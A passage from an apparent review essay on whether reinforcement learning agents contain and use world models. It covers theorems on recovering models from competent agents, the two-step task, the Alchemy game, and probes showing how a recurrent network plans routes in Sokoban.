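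An agent can act optimally by keeping a belief state. Nayebi shows that a competent agent must keep histories apart in memory when they call for opposite bets with good odds. The agent may also keep many distinctions it doesn't need, which would fit the loose match that Kuo and colleagues found between trained agents and ideal ones.

An agent needs much less than a model to tell histories apart. An agent that bets on an event with a 60% chance makes the same bet when the chance is 90%, and Nayebi proved that even perfect betting of this kind does not generally reveal the probabilities. To recover them, the observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until the agent switches. The known odds provide the fixed standard that repeated attempts provided in the original proof. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily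 Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also recover a predictive model when the agent can't see everything, assuming that the observer can restart the episode, recreate a given history and question the agent again.

### How much a single reward reveals

Most reinforcement learning agents have one reward function and can't take new goals as input. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that an optimal policy for a single reward provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about its environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions.

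In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, finding out which policy is optimal provides about 46 bits of information about the environment, if the observer starts out considering every possible environment equally likely, as Harwood and colleagues assume. This is very little, since a full description of the environment would need 1,900 separate probabilities. If each policy assigns one action to each state, there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Finding out which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰. The amount of information is the same for any reward that depends only on the state, provided that some states bring more reward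 than others.

Harwood and colleagues call this a lower bound on the "implicit world model" an optimal agent needs, but they make no claim about its form. A list of 20 stored moves contains all 46 bits, and so does a policy that takes the same action in every state, since learning that this policy is optimal rules out just as many environments. The result also applies only to deterministic, memoryless optimal agents that can see the full state.

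A much older theorem has the same weakness. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They define a regulator as anything that acts on a system to keep the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator acts as a fixed function of the system's state. People interpret that function as a model, but it might be trivial. For example, a greenhouse might have a valve that keeps the water level constant in any weather as long as it stays shut. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut is then perfect. Its action is a fixed function of the weather, but the regulator contains no information about the weather.

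The proof by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because no single response works for all of its goals. An agent that always chooses "at most k" does badly when k is small, and one that always chooses "more than k" does badly when k is large. Nayebi also excludes sets of bets in which the same answer is nearly always right.

To use any of these theorems, the observer must know that the agent is competent. An agent with random wiring would also switch somewhere between k = 0 and k = 10, and the observer would extract a number unrelated to the ice. Richens and colleagues show that even when an agent's beliefs about the world are wrong, the procedure recovers its internal model if its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

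### Changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt proved that agents that cope with changes in how the world works must have learned a *causal* model, one that specifies what influences what. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to cancel a boat trip, and low barometer readings usually come before storms. Past records of readings and storms aren't enough to determine which causes which. But if the agent knows that someone has tampered with the barometer, it should stop relying on the reading. An agent that makes good decisions after every such interference must distinguish a barometer that responds to the weather from one that controls it.

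The proof again depends on finding a switching point. The observer imagines interfering with some variable and varies the probability of the interference until the agent's best decision changes. From enough of these switching points, the observer can reconstruct the causal links and their strengths for everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors grow in proportion to its regret, and the weakest causal links may be lost.

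Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a light and a door change together at every step. An agent can plan for any goal using only the transition probabilities, but these don't generally show whether the light affects the door or the reverse. The agent needs to know which one affects the other only if someone might disable one of them.

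The causal theorem does not cover an agent trained on mazes with different walls. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, but every step in a maze changes the agent's situation. They expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with interference in every relevant variable, which is much more demanding than coping with new walls.

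### What the training tasks have to test

Harwood and colleagues criticise the class of goals in the 2025 theorem as unnatural. Richens and colleagues had already defended it, calling linear temporal logic the natural choice for expressing instructions to agents and citing several existing agents that follow new instructions of this kind without further training. They also thought that simpler sets of tasks would be enough for a proof, and Cifuentes has since shown that much simpler goals are enough. The formal language seems reasonable, but it is less clear whether an agent's training includes anything like the particular goals in the proofs, since developers rarely reward an agent for correctly predicting, for example, how often it will slip on ice.

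Ordinary tasks can sometimes reveal an agent's estimate of P too. Suppose a slip leaves the agent where it was, so that crossing the ice takes 1/P steps on average, and there is also a dry detour. To arrive as soon as possible, the agent should cross the ice if the detour is longer than 1/P steps. Its choice when the detour is five steps long shows whether it treats P as more or less than 0.2. If the training mazes have detours of many lengths, an agent that always chooses well must encode P quite accurately. If the detour is always 50 steps long, the agent only has to treat P as greater than 0.02, and if the ice never lies on a useful route, it doesn't have to encode anything about the ice. Nayebi states the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

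Meta-RL agents pose a further difficulty, because an agent that has just entered a new maze can't be competent at goals that depend on a layout it hasn't seen. An experimenter could let it explore, save the state of its memory, and then give it new goals to test what it has learned about the maze, but most such agents have no input for new goals. Nayebi's theorem about memory fits these agents better, since it treats whatever the agent can't see as hidden state. However, the theorem applies only to histories that the agent's tasks give it a reason to tell apart.

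The theorems also assume a competent agent, and don't show that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt write that agents trained on many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this does not make a simple reward signal sufficient. If the training data are compatible with several different models, no algorithm can reliably pick out the right one. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, but their theorem doesn't rule out model-free training. It implies that if such training produced a sufficiently general agent, that agent would encode a model. It also implies that where nobody can learn an accurate model, whether because the data are too few or the world too complex, nobody can train an agent that is reliably good at goals that take many steps.

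### A recoverable model and a model in use

An agent could pass every test in the original proof without planning. It could consist of two tables. One lists a switching point for each of the 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, such as "7 out of 10" for the icy step. The other has 400 entries, which list a move towards each possible destination from each of the 20 states. Given an either-or goal, the agent compares k with the stored switching point and makes the corresponding opening move. It then follows the stored moves to the icy cell, tries the step, and repeats. It never considers a sequence of future actions or works out where one would lead.

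An observer can still recover an accurate world model from this agent. The first table is nearly a world model already, since dividing each switching point by the number of attempts gives a transition probability. The agent therefore encodes a model and even consults part of it, but only to decide how to bet. It navigates by stored reactions, so by Bush and colleagues' definition it does not plan.

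The information could also be more scattered. An agent might store a separate opening move for every value of k, with no single entry for 0.7. The observer would have to combine the agent's responses to many goals to obtain the number, while the agent only ever uses one response at a time. This agent would need far more storage, so a network of limited size might learn something more compact, but the two-table agent is also compact and doesn't plan.

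Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other particular purpose. Their paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*. The later version's title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what they proved.

The goals in the proof are also unusually easy to achieve without planning, because the agent has unlimited time and makes only one difficult choice, at the start. Navigation under a time limit would be a harder test, since the agent would have to find good routes, not just any route. But in an unchanging environment, an agent could pass that test too by using stored moves.

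The extraction procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans with it badly and so falls short of the level of competence that the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues note that a probe of the network's internal activity could find knowledge that their method might miss in this case. They also claim that their method has an advantage over probes because it needs no access to the network and no training on labelled examples. It can be unclear whether a probe found information in the agent or learned it from the labels.

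To show that the agent uses the model to choose its actions, researchers must intervene inside the network. Richens and colleagues warn that relying on interventions to prove that a model exists risks circular reasoning, because it amounts to assuming that the agent will respond competently to the change. This objection is much weaker if researchers measure the response instead of assuming it. In the two-table agent, for example, changing the entry for the icy step from 0.7 to 0.1 would alter the agent's bets about the ice but not its moves, and it would still walk across the ice wherever that was its stored move.

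## Behavioural tests of agents trained across tasks

Experimenters can test an agent for planning without looking inside it if they give it a task in which planning and habit lead to different choices. Neuroscientists had designed such a task to study how people decide, and in 2016 Wang and colleagues gave a version of it to one of their recurrent networks.

### The two-step task

An agent chooses between two buttons, each of which can open either of two rooms. The left button usually opens the red room, and the right button usually opens the blue one. One room gives a reward more often than the other, and the agent has to find out which. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a button opened its usual room 75% of the time, and the better room gave a reward of 1 on 90% of visits, compared with 10% for the other room.

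Suppose the agent presses left, lands in the blue room through a rare transition, and gets a reward. A simple model-free agent strengthens whatever action came before the reward, so it tends to press left again. A model-based agent raises its estimate of the blue room, predicts that the right button is the likelier way back there, and switches. (Neuroscientists use the two labels for strategies, whatever the agent's design.)

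| Last trial | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual room, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Other room, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Other room, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

After a reward in the "wrong" room, the agent does better to switch buttons. The button that usually opens the better room leads to a reward with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the other button with probability 0.3. If both rooms were equally likely to be better at the start, one reward in the blue room makes blue 90% likely to be the better one. Pressing right then leads to a reward with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and pressing left with probability 0.34.

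Experimenters therefore measure the stay probability, which is how often an agent repeats its first choice after each of the four kinds of trial.

The original 2011 task was less suitable for training an agent by reward. Its common transitions happened 70% of the time, each room offered a further choice, and the chances of reward drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning earns no extra reward under these conditions. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) reported that their model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free agent on 55.8%, while choosing at random wins 50%. In a simplified version with more reliable transitions and a bigger difference in reward between the rooms, the model-based agent won 64.9% and the model-free agent 59.4%. Wang and colleagues also chose a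 version designed so that model-based choices would earn more reward, so their training at least rewarded the behaviour they were looking for.

### A network that chose like a planner

The network was tiny by current standards, with 48 recurrent units. Wang and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic algorithm, a standard model-free method. Each episode had ten trials. The better room was chosen at random for each episode, but the buttons worked the same way throughout training.

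With its weights frozen, the network repeated and switched its choices as in the model-based column of the table. When the experimenters withheld the reward from its input, it did no better than chance, so it was adapting to what happened within the episode. A model-free algorithm had produced a network that behaved as if it were model-based. Wang and colleagues noted that the pattern could be interpreted in other ways.

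Many of the same researchers ran a larger version in 2018, as part of work on a theory of how the brain's prefrontal cortex learns. The better room could now change mid-episode, with a 2.5% chance on each trial, and training took 10,000 episodes of 100 trials. Networks from all eight training runs showed the model-based pattern. The researchers also measured how far events on each trial departed from a network's estimate of future reward. In the network they analysed, these prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89), and a model-free algorithm's errors explained almost none of the remaining variance.

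### Choosing well without looking ahead

By then, Akam and colleagues had shown two quite different ways agents with no lookahead can produce the model-based pattern.

One is a statistical artefact, which can arise even in a plain model-free agent that ignores which room it lands in. When such an agent strongly prefers one button, that button is usually the right one, and pressing the right button tends to lead to rewards in the usual room and misses in the other room. Sorting trials into the four kinds therefore also sorts them by how strong the agent's preference was beforehand. The agent will repeat its choice more often after a reward in the usual room than after one in the other room, even though it learned the same from both. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removes the effect in the simplified task. The artefact probably can't account for the result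 of Wang and colleagues by itself, because such an agent still tends to repeat rewarded choices overall, whereas their network's profile was purely model-based.

The other way is harder to rule out. Consider an agent with four fixed rules:

- after a reward in the red room, press left;
- after a reward in the blue room, press right;
- after a miss in the red room, press right;
- after a miss in the blue room, press left.

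These rules exactly reproduce the model-based column of the table. Akam and colleagues call this strategy "reward-as-cue", because the agent uses the place where it last found or missed a reward as a signal for what to press. The strategy is a habit, though a more sophisticated one than repeating what worked.

This agent's choice depends only on the last trial. After three rewards in the red room and then one miss there, it presses right. An agent that keeps track of the evidence would multiply the odds in favour of the red room by 9 for each reward and divide them by 9 for the miss. That leaves odds of 81 to 1, so it would press left. Experimenters can tell the two agents apart by checking whether events from several trials ago still influence the choice. In the 2018 networks they did, so those networks were not following the four rules.

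Akam and colleagues' second alternative, the "latent-state" agent, has a longer memory. It holds a belief about the task's hidden state, in the form of a probability that the red room is currently the better one, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every trial. It always presses left if red is more likely to be better and right if blue is. It never predicts where a button will take it. In the simplified task, it won about as often as the model-based agent, and its choices looked much the same, including the gradually fading influence of earlier trials.

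Akam and colleagues loosely call this belief a form of world model, but note that it doesn't predict the next state from the chosen action. In the stricter terms used here, the latent-state agent has a state representation and a learned shortcut. It is also the kind of agent we would expect from the theory of the training objective.

### Which strategy the networks learned

The two agents' choices differ slightly. Given enough data, Akam and colleagues could tell which agent had produced a set of choices by fitting both models and seeing which made the choices more probable. They expected this to be harder with real subjects, who provide far fewer trials and may mix strategies.

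In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) trained recurrent networks on the two-stage task and fitted four families of models to the networks' action probabilities. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best, but only the latent-state model gave probabilities consistent with the networks' own on a trial-by-trial basis. The networks' internal activity fell into groups according to the room and the reward. Within each group, the activity lay along a curve, and its position on the curve roughly matched the probability of each action. More training moved the networks closer to the latent-state solution.

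This is good evidence against the particular planner tested, but weaker evidence against lookahead in general. The usual model-based agent differs from the latent-state agent in two ways. It looks ahead, and it learns about each room separately, so a miss in the red room lowers its estimate of red without raising its estimate of blue. The latent-state agent uses the fact that exactly one room is good. A planner could use that fact too, and one that did so in the 2018 experiments explained the network's choices as well as the latent-state agent did.

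A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the red room is the better one. A planner with this belief expects a reward in the red room with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and in the blue room with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. It weights these by the chances of reaching each room and compares the buttons:

value of left − value of right = 0.5 × [(0.1 + 0.8p) − (0.9 − 0.8p)] = 0.8p − 0.4.

This is positive exactly when p is above 0.5, so the planner presses left whenever red is more likely to be the better room. The latent-state agent follows the same rule. Adding randomness doesn't separate them, because in both agents the chance of pressing left can depend on p in the same way. As long as the buttons never change what they do, we can't tell from any amount of behavioural data on this task whether the agent looked ahead.

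### Changing the buttons or the rewards

Akam and colleagues proposed changing what the buttons do. If the left button starts to open the blue room most of the time, a planner that updates its predictions can keep planning in the same way, but the rule "red is better, so press left" becomes wrong. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version of this task in which a cue announces each reversal.

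If such reversals occurred in training, an agent trained across tasks could pass the test by learning a slightly longer table. There are two possible better rooms and two possible arrangements of the buttons, so the table needs only four entries, each giving the correct button for one combination. The test would be much more convincing if the agent had never seen a reversal before, or if there were far too many combinations to store.

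The 2018 researchers took the second approach, acknowledging that the two-step task alone could not show that their networks planned. They built an environment with 32 states and two actions in each, where the same action in the same state always had the same result. One state was worth +5, ten were worth +1 and 21 were worth −1. These rewards were rearranged at random for each episode, and the network received the arrangement as input. There are about 1.4 billion possible arrangements, far more than the number of training episodes. The network had five steps to "ponder" before making five moves.

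On arrangements it had never seen, the network came close to the best possible score. It beat both an agent that simply took the shortest path to the +5 and an agent with a *successor representation*, a stored table of how often each state leads to each other state. Such a table lets an agent estimate values for new rewards without searching. During the pause, the network's estimate of its future reward grew steadily more accurate, and its internal activity began to differ according to which action it would take on its third move.

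This is much better evidence than the two-step result. The network could not have stored a response to each arrangement, so it had to combine the new rewards with information about where its actions led at the time of decision. That is a world model in use, or something very close to one. It is less certain whether this is planning in Bush and colleagues' sense. With two actions and five moves, there are only 32 possible sequences from any starting state, and the network might have compared them. It might instead have worked backwards from the rewards to a value for each first move, without forming a complete sequence. Some of the network's activity anticipated the third move, which suggests that it represented something like a sequence, but the researchers didn't alter that activity to see whether the move changed. They also reported the detailed analyses for only one network.

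The states were arranged the same way in every episode, so the outer loop could build the arrangement into the weights during training. The inner loop only had to adapt to new rewards. An agent in an unfamiliar maze faces a harder problem, because it has to learn the map first and then plan with it.

In more recent work, a network learns to control its own planning. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) combines meta-learning with the theory of rational meta-reasoning, which weighs the benefit of thinking further against the resources it uses. The resulting recurrent network learns which computations to carry out. In planning tasks with several steps, it reproduced key features of how people plan, as well as patterns of human brain activity associated with step-by-step mental simulation. The study extends the 2016 approach considerably, but a network that learns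 when to use a computation such as simulation has not necessarily discovered that computation by itself.

### Matching the best possible agent

Another kind of test compares an agent with the ideal solution to its task. This requires tasks whose ideal solution can be calculated, so Mikulik and colleagues chose fourteen of them. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next random observation in a series, such as the tosses of a biased coin. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden odds.

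The researchers first compared behaviour. For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the ideal agent the same observations and measured how far apart their probabilities were. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards, because different policies can be equally good. Over ten training runs for each task, the trained networks were practically indistinguishable from the ideal agents. In the paper's two illustrated examples, the match held for 30 steps, although the networks had trained on only 20.

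They then tested whether each agent could *simulate* the other by training a small extra network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's. The translated state had to be close to the other agent's actual state, and acting from it had to give the same output.

Translating the trained networks' states into the ideal agent's worked very well, but the reverse didn't always, probably because the networks kept information they didn't need, such as the order of the coin tosses when the counts were enough. Two of a network's states can then correspond to the same state of the ideal agent, and that state isn't enough to tell which of the two the network was in.

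Surprisingly, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well in the slot machine tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that each history puts a large recurrent network with random weights into a distinct state, from which a translator can recover the counts. A good match between memory states is therefore weak evidence that training created anything, so the conclusion has to rest more on the match between outputs. Kuo and colleagues' 2025 comparison on a broader set of tasks was less favourable, which is another reason for caution.

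The networks didn't need to look ahead to do any of this, because the ideal agent in the slot machine tasks doesn't look ahead while playing. It uses the Gittins index, a number calculated beforehand for each possible record of wins and losses on a machine, and plays the machine with the higher number. The index already takes future plays into account. A network that matches this agent tracks evidence well and gives exploration the right value, but it could have learned those values as stored responses.

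The same goes for a more dramatic case of apparent foresight. The eleven-lever game that Kuo and colleagues used goes back to Wang and colleagues, whose agents got five pulls. Pulling the informative lever first gives an average reward of 0.55 on that pull, compared with 1.4 for a random pull of another lever. Over all five pulls, though, it brings in 20.55 on average, against 11 for searching through the other levers one by one. Wang and colleagues' agent learned to pull the informative lever first and then went straight to the best lever every time. The informative lever was always the eleventh, and its reward always identified the best lever in the same way, so "pull the eleventh, then the one it points to" is a complete solution. The outer loop could have found that rule by trial and error without the agent ever weighing the immediate loss against the later gain.

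### Where the agents failed: Alchemy

Mikulik and colleagues warned that on harder tasks, training might not reach the ideal solution. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) reported a clear case in Alchemy, a video game in which the player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron for points. Each episode has its own hidden "chemistry", which determines what each colour of potion does. The chemistry stays the same for the episode's ten trials, each with three new stones and twelve new potions.

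The 167,424 possible chemistries have a lot in common. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has found out what red does doesn't need to test green.

The researchers built an ideal player, which keeps a belief about the chemistry and searches through the possible actions for the rest of the trial. It scored 284 points per episode. They also wrote a crude program that picks a stone and applies potions at random until the stone reaches the highest value. It scored 146. The two reinforcement learning agents scored 140 and 156. The higher-scoring agent did no better in a symbolic version of the game, which replaces the images with a list of features and removes the need to move around. It scored 155 there after a billion training episodes, or about 6,000 for every possible chemistry. That score is 7% of the way from the crude program's score to the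 ideal player's.

The agent also played crudely, using as many potions in the tenth trial as in the first, whereas the ideal player used fewer as it learned. The agent's random dipping produced enough evidence to work out the chemistry, but its later choices reflected neither that evidence nor the fact that potions come in opposite pairs.

Alchemy meets all four of the Conjecture post's conditions for inner learning, yet the agent failed to learn to learn, so the conditions don't ensure that training will produce an inner learning procedure.

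To find out what was missing, Wang, King and colleagues gave the agent extra information. When they gave it the chemistry in the symbolic game, its score came close to the ideal player's. When they gave it only the ideal player's current belief, it did nearly as well, and it began to use fewer potions in later trials. The agent could evidently choose a good series of potions when given information about their effects, but it couldn't discover those effects itself.

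Another change was made only during training and gave the agent no help at test time. The researchers had the agent also report how many stones and potions of each kind were on the table, and what the chemistry was. In the symbolic game, this alone brought it near the ideal score. Oddly, reporting the counts helped more than reporting the chemistry, although the agent could have worked out the counts from what it observed. Reward by itself seems to have been too weak a signal to teach the network a usable description of the table, which it needed to interpret its experiments.

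In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) built a world model and planning into their agent. They trained a transformer on a million episodes of random play in symbolic Alchemy to predict the next observation and reward. They then added a tree search that uses these predictions to explore possible action sequences before each move. The agent clearly outperformed the model-free agents using a thousandth as many training episodes.

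Two agents came close to the ideal score on Alchemy, and both had a richer training signal than reward alone. Pinon and colleagues' agent learned from every observation and also had a search procedure, so its success may not be due to search. The agent that learned to count and report had no search procedure. These results don't establish that Alchemy requires planning or that model-free training can't produce it. Wang, King and colleagues analysed only one agent in depth, and its failure may be due more to how it was trained than to model-free learning in general.

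### Whether agents need to learn to learn

Even where meta-RL works, a simpler method may do just as well. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared meta-RL with *multi-task pretraining*, in which an agent trains on many tasks at once without being specifically trained to adapt to new ones. To learn a new task, the agent just continues training on it, which is called fine-tuning. Earlier studies had mostly tested meta-RL on variations of a single task, such as the same maze with a different goal. On three benchmarks where the new tasks were more than variations of the old ones, pretraining with fine-tuning did as well as meta-RL or better. It also tends to need less computation.

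*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) similarly found that, for simulated robots that learn by copying demonstrations, multi-task pretraining did better than meta-learning with access to the same data. Fine-tuning an agent trained in only one standard environment did worse than multi-task pretraining in most conditions, but became a practical alternative to meta-learning when there were more demonstrations.

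Given these comparisons, good performance on many new tasks isn't enough to show that an agent has learned an inner learning procedure, let alone that it plans. Its designers may just have trained it a little longer on each new task.

However, fine-tuning takes time. In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step task, an episode lasts ten trials, and then the better room is chosen at random again. Ordinary reinforcement learning would barely have begun to change the weights by then, while a network that keeps a belief about the better room in its memory can choose well after one or two rewards. An agent that gets only a few attempts at each task, or whose task keeps changing, needs a way to adapt faster than its weights can change.

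The methods are also less distinct than they sound. A pretrained agent that has a memory and can see the results of its actions may develop an inner loop that its training wasn't designed to produce, as the Conjecture post argued. Both comparisons measured only how well the agents performed, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned or meta-trained agents contained a world model or planned with one.

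## Inside an agent that learned to plan: the Sokoban studies

To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to look at what its network computes before it acts. The agent they have examined most closely plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. It learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of levels.

### The rules of the game

The board in these studies is an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes, four targets and some squares that are walls. The player moves one square at a time and wins by getting every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the next square is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once.

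The player can't push a box away from a wall, because they would have to stand where the wall is. A box against a wall can therefore only slide along it, and a box in a corner can't be moved at all. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved, although the player can keep walking around until time runs out. A push can also make a level unsolvable by blocking the player's way. Suppose one target is at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and its target are at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target brings an immediate reward but blocks the corridor.

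The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gets 10 for completing the level. It also loses 0.01 points per step in some experiments and 0.1 in others. An episode ends after about 120 steps.

Each level has its own walls, boxes and targets, so it is a separate task, and the level generator defines the task distribution. Even with no walls, there are about 310 billion ways to place four boxes and four targets on separate squares. An agent can't have stored the solution to a level it has never seen, but it may have learned rules of thumb that work on many levels.

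### The DRC network and how well it plays

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents at DeepMind on 900,000 such levels. Their network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory with the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 64 numbers for every square, half for storage and half for output to the rest of the network. The layer updates a square's numbers using the picture of the board, the square's current numbers and those of its eight neighbours, with the same weights at every square. Each square also receives a summary of the whole board, so distant information doesn't have to travel one square at a time.

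The network stacks several of these layers and runs the whole stack several times, called ticks, before each action. DRC(3,3), the version in most of the studies, has three layers and three ticks, so it performs nine layer updates per move. The memory carries over to the next move. Nothing in the code predicts the next board or searches through possible moves.

Guez and colleagues chose not to define planning by an agent's inner workings. They tested whether the agent behaved as a planner should, which for them meant handling new situations, learning from relatively few examples and playing better with more time. They first compared it with other networks after a billion steps of training:

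| Agent | Built-in structure for planning | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| ResNet (deep network without memory) | None | 96% |
| I2A | Learned model and imagined rollouts | 84% |
| LSTM (memory not laid out as a board) | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Network shaped like a search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Network shaped like a planning algorithm | 56% |

I2A's designers had reported 90% under somewhat different training conditions, still well below DRC. Bush and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison in which DRC agents outperformed the model-based agent MuZero at Sokoban. An agent can therefore play Sokoban very well without a built-in model or search. These results don't show that DRC plans, though, because good rules of thumb could beat a search that relies on a poor model.

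When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. They also trained agents on levels with four boxes and tested them on levels with seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, while I2A's designers had reported a loss of 34% in the same kind of test.

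To test whether extra computing time helped, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running on the same picture. With these "thinking steps", DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which were ones that a weaker agent had failed ten times. The LSTM agent did not improve. This is the strongest behavioural hint of planning, because a fixed table of responses would gain nothing from seeing the same picture again.

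Guez and colleagues also varied the number of ticks while keeping the number of layers times ticks at nine. DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good as DRC(3,3). When they trained on the medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) did better, solving 94% of levels compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). So a network with enough layers doesn't need several ticks per move. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ticks, because the networks with more layers also have more weights.

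### Extra time and walking in circles

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and studied what it gained from extra thinking time. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with these steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In one such level, the agent without thinking steps pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked a second box while moving a third. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in a different order and solved the level.

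Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. But the number of thinking steps was barely correlated with how many positions A*, a textbook search algorithm, examined on the same level, so if the network searches, it doesn't search like A*. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the agent solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

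The agent also took extra time without prompting. This version of the game had no action for standing still, but the agent sometimes walked in a small circle back to where it started, without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps.

Training won't necessarily eliminate walking in circles, even though this agent loses 0.1 points per step. Six extra steps reduce its score by only 0.6 points, while completing a level adds 10. Ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards, the detour raises the expected score if it increases the chance of completing the level by more than 6 percentage points.

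Three experiments support the idea that the agent walks in circles to gain time to think. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps (the median solution length) in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, these agents stood still more often, while the total time they spent on cycles and standing still stayed about the same.

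A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, so there is little evidence that the network represents this. The agent may wander because no move is strongly favoured until a plan has formed.

### Reading future moves from the network's memory

The evidence so far comes from behaviour. Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself inside a DRC(3,3) agent. The agent had trained for 250 million transitions (steps) and solved 97.3% of unseen ordinary levels.

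They started with a hypothesis about how such a network would store a plan. Its memory has a place for every square, so it might store two facts about each square there. These are the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The values can be drawn on the board as arrows that trace the routes of the agent and the boxes.

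The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer to predict one of these values from only the 32 numbers stored for one square. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels to get training data and on 1,000 others to test the probes. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the network's memory.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each value with F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Here P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and R is the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over the five values, the scores for the second layer were:

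| Prediction for a square | Memory, one square | Picture, one square | Memory, 3×3 squares | Picture, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The probe for one square has only 160 weights, far too few to solve the puzzle, so the network must have done most of the computation. Adding the neighbouring squares to the input hardly improved the predictions from the network's memory, so the network seems to store each arrow at its own square.

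A network could also store a plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the picture. The network seems to store its plan as a map of the route rather than a list of moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues adapted part of this probe design and trained their own probes on harder levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

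Such probes show that the network encodes what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. This is not enough to show that it plans, because a network could also produce the arrows in a single pass, as a learned response to the layout, without comparing alternatives.

### How the arrows form and change

If the network evaluates its plans, the arrows should change as it finds problems. Bush and colleagues designed levels where such changes would be visible and decoded the arrows after each tick.

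In one level, the arrows first led a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This short route was impossible because the box, once in the corridor, would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. Over the following ticks, these arrows disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes could reach only that target. Within a few ticks, the arrows for the other box led to a different target.

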